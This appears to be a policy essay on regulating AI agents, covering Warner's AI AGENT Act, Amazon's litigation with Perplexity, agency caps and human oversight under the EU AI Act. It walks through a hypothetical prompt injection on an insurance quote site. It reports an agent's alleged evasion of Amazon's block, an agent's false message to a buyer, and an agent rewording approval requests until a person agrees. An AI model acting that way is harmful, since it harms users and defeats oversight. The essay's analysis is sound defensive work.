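Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wants to put a duty of loyalty into federal law. He released a discussion draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act on 29 June 2026. The *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would give people a right to use agents on the biggest online platforms and would put duties on those agents.

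The draft would let users of large online platforms appoint "custodial user agents", software agents that manage their purchases, posts, account settings and other interactions on the same terms as if the users did so themselves. A user must expressly authorise the agent in a manner that is "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

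The platform would have to keep an interface open to these agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, and offer rival agents access equivalent to its own agent's. It could charge for heavy use in proportion to its costs, and set security standards. If it turned an agent away under those standards, it would have to give its reasons, allow time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days), and report the refusal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The agent's provider could appeal to the FTC.

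In return, a custodial user agent would have to:

- protect the user's data and use it only for the delegated service, never for advertising, profiling or sale;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or departing from the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
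- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable authorisation, and only if the same duties bind that agent.

No contract, terms of service or user consent could waive these duties. Had they applied in Robb's case, Meta could have pointed to the permissions he had granted, but it would still have had to argue that he could reasonably expect Muse to send a stranger to his house.

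Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the platforms' interfaces. The FTC could let them register by attesting to their own compliance, and would have 180 days to evaluate each registration or delegate the evaluation to a certification body. An agent could apparently be in use for almost six months before any outsider checked it. Certification bodies would publish standards and reassess agents periodically, and a certificate would create a presumption of compliance that a complainant could rebut. No single platform or agent provider could own a certification body or supply most of its revenue, although four providers could each provide a quarter. The FTC could remove providers from the register, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

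The bill's listed duties include no spending cap or expiry date. The FTC might add such limits if it sets the scope of access for particular kinds of commerce, but a drafter who borrows from the bill should write them in. The definition of a custodial user agent depends on dealings with a large platform, one above the 50-million threshold, so an agent that deals only with smaller insurers might owe no duty of loyalty. However, the draft treats people who run an agent only for their own use as providers, so a hobbyist would have to register with the FTC.

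Warner formally introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill as pending in that committee and expects it to change there. The firm also notes that the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority.

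### Goodman's criticisms

Goodman supports many of the draft's aims but doubts that anyone can yet build what it requires. It is feasible to record what an agent did, but not to record reliably why, because the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its action. When several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to any of them. Goodman does not think these problems defeat the draft, since Congress can fund and push the development of auditing methods, but a duty will do little while nobody can check whether it is being met.

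The draft also relies on the FTC for enforcement, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. Goodman thinks some of the draft, especially the registration requirement, assumes a more independent FTC than now exists. The risk is that whoever controls the register can decide which companies' agents may enter the largest platforms. Certification by independent bodies would reduce this risk a little, but the FTC also chooses those bodies.

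Goodman thinks that focusing on commerce lets the draft avoid the hardest free-speech arguments but leaves platforms free to favour themselves elsewhere, for instance in the communications they promote. The draft also doesn't address what people lose when they hand over mental work.

### When limits take choices away

Every limit on an agent also limits the person using it. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mostly wealthy people now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent can challenge an unfair charge or compare the small print of twenty contracts, which few people have the patience to do. If a platform can shut agents out whenever it likes, its customers lose that help and may have only the platform's own agent to turn to. Pattison and colleagues propose three principles to prevent this.

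Anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent. The agent needs no entitlement of its own because it exercises the user's, much as a surrogate exercises a patient's right to decide about treatment.

**Transparency.** Platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and whoever authorised them. Where a person could browse anonymously, the agent should only have to show that somebody has authorised it.

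**Proportional restriction.** A platform should restrict agents only to address a concrete risk. The restriction must reduce that risk, milder measures must be insufficient, and the drawbacks must not outweigh the benefits. A platform may restrict agents to prevent fraud, limit server load, protect other people's privacy or respect a support group's wish to remain a place for humans, but not to lock in customers or keep out competitors.

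A platform may usually stop a customer from lending their account to a friend, so proponents of delegation have to explain why software is different. They answer that the friend might otherwise have been a paying customer, while an AI agent gets no private benefit from the access. This answer is weak because the agent's provider may well benefit, through subscriptions, data or commissions. The case for access therefore depends on something like the duties in Warner's bill, which stop the provider from using the customer's entitlement for its own ends.

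Agents may also cost platforms more to serve than people do. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request can generate twenty times as much traffic as a person would. That could justify a fee, which Warner's bill allows, more easily than a ban.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, have been in court since November 2025 over what an AI agent may do on a user's behalf. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop in the user's own Amazon account. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon alleges it put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released an update to get around it within 24 hours. Amazon also demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as the Chrome browser, according to Search Engine Journal. Perplexity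 argued that a user's agent inherits the user's permissions.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court barred Comet's assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, but the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the issue as new to the court. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to show that Perplexity had broken either law. The judges also feared that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals, and wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon,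 Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling on its bid to block Perplexity, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws, so agents did not gain a right to enter Amazon, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service. Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, telling shoppers that using an unauthorised agent breached conditions they had agreed to, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint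 accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. This could matter a good deal, because the August ruling rested on the finding that users reached Amazon through their own computers.

If the agent is the user's tool, the user may also be the one who breaches the contract. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, thinks Amazon might bring claims against Perplexity's users. Few shoppers will know they are taking this risk when they tell an agent to buy something.

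Some of Amazon's objections to Muse would satisfy Pattison and colleagues' principles. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment details, which it keeps in secure storage. It is fair to ask Muse to identify itself, and Meta could make it do so without removing anything its users need. But Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. A shopper might use an agent to avoid those parts, and protecting Amazon's influence over what people buy is a poor reason to block agents.

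Warner's bill would settle some of this by making platforms provide a separate access point for registered agents, where agents identify themselves and the platform can check them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Comet does. Rule-makers who require a separate access point will have to decide whether agents may still use the browser.

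### Capping the agency of the software

A mandate limits what one agent may do for one principal. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose limiting the software itself, whatever mandate it receives. They treat a system's agency as separate from its intelligence and divide it into three traits. Preference rigidity is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking. Goal persistence is how hard it keeps trying when it meets obstacles. A highly independent agent shopping for home insurance would guess the age of the roof, and a highly persistent one would keep trying new insurers after dozens of refusals.

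Their method works inside the large language model (LLM) that runs the agent. At each layer of the model, its internal state is a long list of numbers, *h*. Researchers would record these numbers while the model worked through tasks that called for more or less of a trait, and train a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to read the trait's level from them. The training also yields a direction, *v*, along which the trait increases. To raise or lower the trait, the system adds a multiple of that direction as the model runs:

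*h* → *h* + *αv*

Someone sets a target between −1 and 1 on an "agency slider", and a controller adjusts *α* until the probe's reading reaches that target. An *α* of 1 shifts the reading on a fixed set of test tasks by one standard deviation.

Chen and colleagues used this technique in 2024 to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph expect it to work for agency too, but they report no experiment and say the approach still needs to be tested empirically. If it works, they want regulators to require tests before release, cap agency at lower levels in sensitive fields, let insurers price policies by agency level, and ban systems above a fixed ceiling.

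Such a ceiling would be hard to enforce at present. A regulator would need access to the model's internal state, which companies with closed models would have to grant. Anyone can download an open model and remove the control. A legal limit also has to mean the same thing for every company. This one would be set in standard deviations, which measure how much a particular model's readings vary on the test tasks, so the same number could describe quite different behaviour in two models.

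An agent also includes the code that runs its model. A few ordinary lines can restart the model on the same task every time it gives up, making the system extremely persistent even though the probe inside the model still reads "low". A regulator would therefore have to test how the complete product behaves. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that would test agents this way.

Low agency is not always in the user's interest either. When the old insurer's agent refuses to refund the unused months of the policy, the homeowner wants an agent that keeps trying after the first refusal. A cap on persistence that applied only to consumers' agents would put consumers at a disadvantage against companies whose agents had no such cap.

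For now, it is more practical to limit the tools a model can use, the money it can spend and the hours it can run. A bank or an app store can check those limits without knowing anything about the model's internal state. Probes may still be useful in a developer's own safety tests, where a rough reading is better than none.

### A mandate for the insurance agent

The homeowner from the earlier example pays $2,200 a year for a policy that expires on 31 January. The mandate below lists each term, and the last column shows what could stop a breach if the agent ignored the wording.

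| Term | Wording | What could stop a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The agent may get quotes for this house, buy one policy and cancel the old one. It may not remove any cover, lower any limit, raise the deductible above $2,500 or accept a less generous way of paying claims. | Account permissions can block unrelated tasks; only a careful reading of the policy will reveal lost cover |
| Order of steps | The agent may cancel the old policy only after the new insurer confirms in writing that cover starts the same day. | A software check that holds back the cancellation until the confirmation arrives |
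| Spending | At most $2,200 for the year, including taxes and fees, paid to one insurer. | A single-use card with that limit |
| Disclosure | The agent may give insurers the address, the building's details and past claims. It may give the Social Security number only to the insurer the homeowner chooses. | A data store that releases only the listed items |
| Duration | The mandate ends when the switch is complete, and on 31 January at the latest. | Logins that expire |
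| Revocation | The homeowner can end the mandate with one message. The agent then stops and withdraws any open application. | Cancelling the card and the logins |
| Passing on | The agent may use insurers' own quoting tools but may not hand the task to another agent or company. | Logins that work only for this agent |
| Loyalty | The agent ranks policies by the homeowner's interests alone. Neither it nor its provider may take payment from an insurer. | Nothing at the time; audits and penalties afterwards |

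Suppose the agent finds a policy for $2,060, which saves $140. The deductible and main limits are the same, but the new insurer pays only the depreciated value of an old roof, while the current one pays for a new roof. A storm then destroys the homeowner's roof, which is fifteen years into a twenty-year life and costs $16,000 to replace. The new policy pays about $4,000 before the deductible, $12,000 less than the old policy would have paid.

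A mandate that listed only the price, the deductible and the limits would have allowed this purchase. The words "a less generous way of paying claims" forbid it, but they help only if the agent finds the roof clause and recognises what it means. If it misses the clause, a duty of care may give the homeowner grounds for a complaint afterwards. A better rule would require the agent to list every difference between the two policies before it buys. The homeowner, or a second program that only compares policies, could then notice the roof clause.

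Suppose one of the quote sites contains hidden instructions for visiting agents to send the customer's full file to a "verification partner" and pay a $300 fee. This is a prompt injection, an attack that works because language models sometimes fail to distinguish their user's instructions from other text they read. The mandate clearly forbids the payment, but it is also text that the model reads, and a model that obeys the hidden instructions may disregard the mandate.

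The limits enforced outside the model are more reliable. The card declines the $300 payment because the partner is not the approved insurer, and the data store withholds the Social Security number. The address and claims history still leak, because the agent may give those to any insurer and the store cannot verify that the partner is one. Checking each recipient against the state's list of licensed insurers would prevent most of this leakage. A rule-maker should therefore require providers to enforce mandate terms outside the model wherever possible, because a rule that only requires agents to "follow the user's limits" would rely on the hijacked model to enforce its own restrictions.

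### What loyalty does not cure

A loyal agent can still treat other people badly. Muse's false message to the buyer, for example, arguably helped Robb's sale. Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors, whose work The Regulatory Review also summarises, want agents in high-stakes settings to refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the principal. That would limit loyalty, but agents could still harm the other party through lawful conduct, including some lies.

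A loyal agent may also make its principal less likely to change. Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, whose article Goodman discusses, argue that people exercise judgement when they shop, because they have to balance price against ethics or quality and sometimes change what they want in the process. An agent that learns from past purchases may become what they call "a machine for freezing the self", because it keeps supplying what the person used to like and keeps them from encountering things that might have changed their mind. A more faithful agent could make this worse, because it would follow their past choices more closely.

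This is a prediction, and Bartholomew and Becher may overvalue shopping. Many people buy the same coffee for twenty years without help from software, and comparing home insurance doesn't shape anyone's character. The argument is stronger for books, news, clothes, food and gifts to charity, because choosing them helps people find out what they care about. A teenager whose agent has bought all their clothes since they were thirteen has had much less practice at this than one who chose their own and sometimes chose badly.

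A mandate can help a little by requiring the agent to ask about preferences again each year, instead of inferring them from old receipts, or to include one option that the principal's history would not predict. A principal who enjoys choosing can also leave that part of the task out of the mandate. The law can require providers to offer these settings, but a law requiring people to browse for themselves would be odd.

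## Making human approval and oversight real

The homeowner's mandate forbids the agent from buying a policy that pays claims less generously, but this only helps if somebody notices the clause about old roofs. Legislators often assign such checks to a person by requiring "human oversight" or "a human in the loop". A company can meet this requirement in several ways, which catch different mistakes.

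### Four forms of oversight

Take an insurer whose agent looks after customers' accounts. It changes addresses, pays refunds, replies to complaints and cancels policies.

The insurer could require an employee to approve every action before the agent takes it. This can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw, since no one has to decide beforehand which actions to check, and the reviewer can stop any error they spot before it affects customers. It makes sense for a new agent whose weaknesses the insurer doesn't yet know, or for one that acts only a few times a day. On a busy account team, it slows the agent to the reviewer's pace, and nearly everything the reviewer reads is correct.

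If only risky actions need approval, the agent can correct a customer's phone number by itself but has to ask before it cancels their insurance policy. The reviewer gets fewer requests and has more reason to take each one seriously. However, someone has to decide in advance which actions are risky, and some risks are easy to miss. For example, an error in a routine change of address can send the renewal notice to the wrong house and cause the customer's cover to lapse.

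Live monitoring doesn't slow the agent down, because it works without waiting while a person watches and can stop it. The watcher may also see patterns that no single request would reveal, such as thirty refused refunds in ten minutes. But a stop control only helps if the watcher can react before the harm is done, and an agent can email one customer's bank details to another in under a second. It is also hard to stay attentive. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour.

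Reviewing decisions afterwards does not slow the agent down. The reviewer can also compare similar cases and notice, for example, that the agent turns down more refunds in one part of town. Later review works for mistakes that the insurer can correct at its own expense, such as an overpaid refund, but it does not help a customer whose house burns down the night after their policy is cancelled by mistake.

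Most insurers will want a mixture of these methods. A person must approve decisions in the approval class before they take effect, but can review a sample of the decisions the agent is free to make alone the next day. Monitoring is worth adding for both classes, mainly to catch an agent that has started making many bad decisions. None of this is enough for a reserved decision, because a person has to make that decision themselves rather than approve the agent's choice.

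### How well reviewers catch errors

All four forms depend on a person noticing errors, and automation bias makes people worse at that. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students who relied on it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges.

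Experienced reviewers are better at catching an AI system's mistakes, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

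The largest test on agents comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what, and approving the command did no damage.

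Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers who saw it early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it about 5% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and let through 6 that testers had refused. These counts imply that adding a human reviewer to the software would have raised the share blocked only from 89% to 89.6%.

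Anthropic published this to explain why auto mode was becoming the default, and customers who leave the agent running longer get more work out of it. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode blocks safe commands. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

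Dangerous commands are also the easiest errors to leave to software, because most engineers would agree on what counts as one. There is no such agreement on which insurance the homeowner should choose, so if an automated check approves the purchase as safe, no person has chosen the policy. This matters because Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, although the published data cover only coding.

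### What users approve in practice

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. This is much weaker evidence of inattention than the planted commands, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the requests from an agent that is right 98% of the time. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests are probably safe and routine.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. This may be because plans contain more to disagree with than single commands do. Still, users see a plan when they can choose between ways of doing the job, and they review it once rather than dozens of times. A user reviewing a plan acts more like a consultant than an approver. Since people's attention is limited, rule-makers should focus it on that stage.

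Many users also turn off approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. A law that requires an agent to ask for approval must therefore also specify whether users may turn the requests off, and for which actions.

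People who let an agent act without their approval may still be paying attention to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

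That may well be right, but people don't always interrupt an agent to correct it. When Anthropic had Claude classify users' reasons for interrupting, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they already had what they needed. The agent also stops by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. These questions are useful, but they leave the agent to judge when it needs help.

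The February study also covered almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude judged only 0.8% of these actions to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 400 actions a day would need approval for about three irreversible ones, which one person could examine properly. However, nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. The share would probably be higher for an insurer's agent, which sends more letters and moves more money.

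### Four hundred actions a day

Suppose the insurer's agent takes 400 actions a day and gets 8 of them wrong. The insurer can have one person check every action, or use software to flag the 20 most likely to be wrong and have the person check only those. Each check takes 90 seconds. Assume that a reviewer who checks all 400 gets tired and catches 60% of the errors, while one who checks only 20 stays fresh and catches 90% of the errors among those 20.

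| Arrangement | Time per day | Errors the reviewer sees | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 400 actions | 10 hours | 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Check 20 flagged actions, good flags | 30 minutes | 6 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Check 20 flagged actions, poor flags | 30 minutes | 4 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

Selective review saves the insurer nine and a half hours however good the flags are, but it lets fewer errors through only if the flags are good. If the flagged actions contain *k* of the 8 errors, then 8 − 0.9*k* get through, which is fewer than 3.2 only when *k* is at least 6. Whether selective review is safer therefore depends on the quality of the flagging software. The insurer can't judge that quality from the reviewer's own record, because the reviewer catches nine out of ten of the errors they see in either case.

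The insurer can find out whether the flags are good by having someone check a random sample of the actions that the software did not flag. Checking 40 a day would take another hour. Over 20 working days, assuming the reviewer spots every error in the sample, they would find about 4 errors if the flags are good and about 8 if they are poor. Numbers this small vary a lot by chance, so one month's results can warn of a problem, but the insurer would need several months of results to judge whether the flags are good.

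The 60% catch rate is generous given Anthropic's study. If the insurer's reviewer did only as well as the paid testers, a 10-hour review of all 400 actions would miss about 7 of the 8 errors. The 90% rate is also an assumption, but there is some reason to expect the reviewer to do better on a short list. With good flags, almost a third of the listed actions are wrong, compared with one in fifty of all the day's actions, so the reviewer has a reason to keep looking.

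The arithmetic also gives all errors the same weight. Wrongly cancelling a family's policy can do far more harm than misspelling thirty street names, so the software should flag actions based on both how likely they are to be wrong and how much harm they could do.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

Governments wrote human oversight into law well before AI agents were common. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others required officials to use their discretion or to be meaningfully involved. Green concluded from research on human judgement that people mostly cannot do what these policies require.

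Green's second criticism was that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look legitimate. An agency can answer complaints about its software by pointing to the official who checks it, and that official may also take the blame for its errors. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get democratic approval before adopting the algorithm.

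Green was writing about software that gives an official advice on a case, such as a risk score for a defendant. Agents make the problem harder, since one reviewer may face hundreds of actions a day. But logs and planted errors now make it fairly easy to produce the evidence Green demanded. A rule-maker could adopt that part of the proposal by requiring a deployer to measure its reviewers' error-detection rate before relying on them as a safeguard.

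### What Article 14 of the AI Act demands

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classifies as high-risk, which are also the subject of most of its other requirements. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider either builds the means of oversight into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out. These measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

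The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

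Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Depending on the risk, a provider might comply by having people approve a few actions, monitor the system live, or both. Reviewing actions afterwards is very unlikely to be enough on its own, because the overseer must be able to intervene while the system is running. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must each confirm it separately. EU or national law may waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

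The duty about automation bias is weaker than it looks. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the insurer using the system decides whether one employee has to check 400 actions in a day.

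In a later flight experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong recommendations but did not help them notice problems the automated aid had failed to report. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone. The AI Act's requirement of two separate confirmations may work better than having two people work together, if the second person does not know the first person's answer.

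### Which agents count as high-risk

An agent is high-risk only if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the list's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes agents that screen job applicants or set the price of life or health insurance, but not the homeowner's shopping agent or a home insurer's pricing agent.

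A company cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a person to the process. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Human oversight is a duty that follows from the classification, so it cannot be grounds for exemption. An employer that turns an ordinary assistant into an agent for screening CVs takes on the provider's duties.

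Splitting the work among several agents will not avoid the high-risk classification either. The law firm Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* explains that the draft guidelines treat linked systems as one for classification. The Act exempts some systems on the Annex III list that do only minor or preparatory work. Cuatrecasas reads this exemption as unavailable to an agentic system whose joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

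General-purpose agents are the difficult case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat an agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. For example, a company that sells a general-purpose assistant to small businesses would have to either say clearly in all its materials that the assistant is not for screening job applicants or comply with the high-risk rules. Providers classify their own agents under the supervision of national authorities, and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

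None of these duties applies yet. The rules were due to cover high-risk systems on the Annex III list from 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but the draft guidelines give a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

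### Whether Article 14 fits agents

The EU drafted the AI Act before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that people can rarely have over agents. To monitor a system, an overseer has to be able to follow it, but agents may work faster than anyone can read and may pass tasks to other agents. Someone has to specify the trigger for an automatic shutdown in advance, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation can fail in ways the trigger doesn't cover.

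They add that reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to. If someone presses stop halfway through the insurance switch, no such state may exist, because the old insurer may refuse to take the customer back on the same terms.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap in the Act, which requires providers to specify oversight measures but, in their reading, does not clearly oblige deployers to carry them out. Deployers do have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if serious risks appear. Providers often build on another company's model, and the Act does not entitle them to enough detail about how that model behaves. Close supervision is also expensive and removes much of the reason for buying an agent.

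Their point about deployers is open to dispute. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and leaves them free to organise their own staff "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording seems to imply that deployers will implement those measures. A court could reasonably read it as a duty, but an inspector would be in a stronger position if the Act made the duty explicit.

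Article 14 regulates design, so the difficulty of stopping an agent safely is a weaker objection to it than it first appears. A provider can build in a safe order of steps, as the homeowner's mandate does, or make the agent hold payments for an hour or slow down when a person is watching. If no design lets an agent halt safely while it is deciding who gets a loan, that is a reason not to use it for lending. Gardhouse and colleagues' objections about speed and unforeseen failures are stronger, since neither a stop button nor a better screen will help an overseer who does not know that anything is wrong.

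The European Commission holds that the AI Act already covers agents. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* explains that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are sufficient, but describes the Commission's regulatory thinking about agents as "only preliminary". Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft guidelines for clarifying when a general-purpose agent is high-risk. But these cover only classification, and the Commission has promised separate guidelines on what the requirements mean in practice. A deployer planning for December 2027 needs to know how much live monitoring Article 14 requires for an agent that takes an action every few seconds.

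### Rules on interfaces

A person can only oversee what an agent's interface shows them, so rule-makers may want to regulate the interface. Laws already do this elsewhere, for example by requiring an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agentic systems from products, research papers and open-source projects, and identifies six interface features that a law could require.

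| Feature | What the user gets | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning, plans and actions | A step-by-step trace of the agent's work | The stated reasons may not be the real ones; too much detail buries the user |
| Transfer of control | A way to pause the agent or take over | The agent may leave a step half finished |
| Watch mode | The agent requires supervision on sensitive sites and records less there | The user may look without paying attention |
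| Custom rules | The user decides when the agent must ask | The agent may misread a vague rule or nudge the user towards yes |
| Editable memory | The user can correct or delete what the agent has stored about them | The provider may hide the option deep in a menu |
| Visible sandbox (a sealed-off area where the agent works) | The user can see whether the seal is holding | A poor measure may show a broken sandbox as sound |

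Feng and colleagues suggest that regulators begin with the features companies have least reason to offer on their own. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because customers like it, but few report on the condition of the sandbox. Feng and colleagues also want independent evaluators to check that each feature works as the rule intends, and tests with users to catch rules that backfire. Europe's cookie banners, for example, were supposed to give people a choice about tracking, but most people click whatever makes the banner go away. Both precautions are wise because the study catalogued interfaces and did not measure whether any of the features makes people better overseers.

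Approval requests need their own rules. Besides listing the differences between the two policies, the request to the homeowner should state what the agent is about to do, what it will cost and which steps can't be undone. Refusing should take no more effort than agreeing. If the agent asks again after a refusal, the new request should show the earlier one and what has changed since. Otherwise an agent can keep rewording the same request until the person agrees.

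### What an inspector should check

An organisation can have a written oversight policy, a training certificate for every reviewer and a log full of approvals even though nobody reads the requests. Four checks can reveal this.

| Check | How to do it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time per approval | Compare when each request appeared with when the reviewer answered | A few seconds for a long document, or the same time for every request |
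| Refusal rate | Set it beside the agent's error rate in a separate sample | Far fewer refusals than errors |
| Planted errors | Mix harmless false requests with the real ones, early and late in the shift | A low catch rate, or one that falls during the day |
| Power to stop | Hold an unannounced drill | The reviewer needs permission, or queued actions still go ahead |

The first check can start without logs, by dividing the length of a shift by the number of approvals. One person who approves 400 actions in an eight-hour shift without a break has at most an average of 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 90 seconds under the employer's own guidance, the employer breaks that guidance whenever it assigns this workload.

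The refusal rate means little unless the agent's error rate is also known. The insurer's agent is wrong in 2% of cases, so a reviewer who refuses 2% of its requests may be catching every error or refusing the wrong requests. A reviewer who refuses only 0.1% is letting most of the errors through. Inspectors should not set a target refusal rate, because reviewers with a quota will refuse valid requests to meet it.

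Planted errors are the most informative check. Airports use them when they insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The planted requests must do nothing if the reviewer approves them, as in Anthropic's study, and reviewers should know that some will come but not when. An inspector needs a fair number of them. If a reviewer catches 20 out of 20, the inspector can be 95% confident that the true catch rate is above 86%, but a reviewer who misses half of all errors could catch 3 out of 3 by chance.

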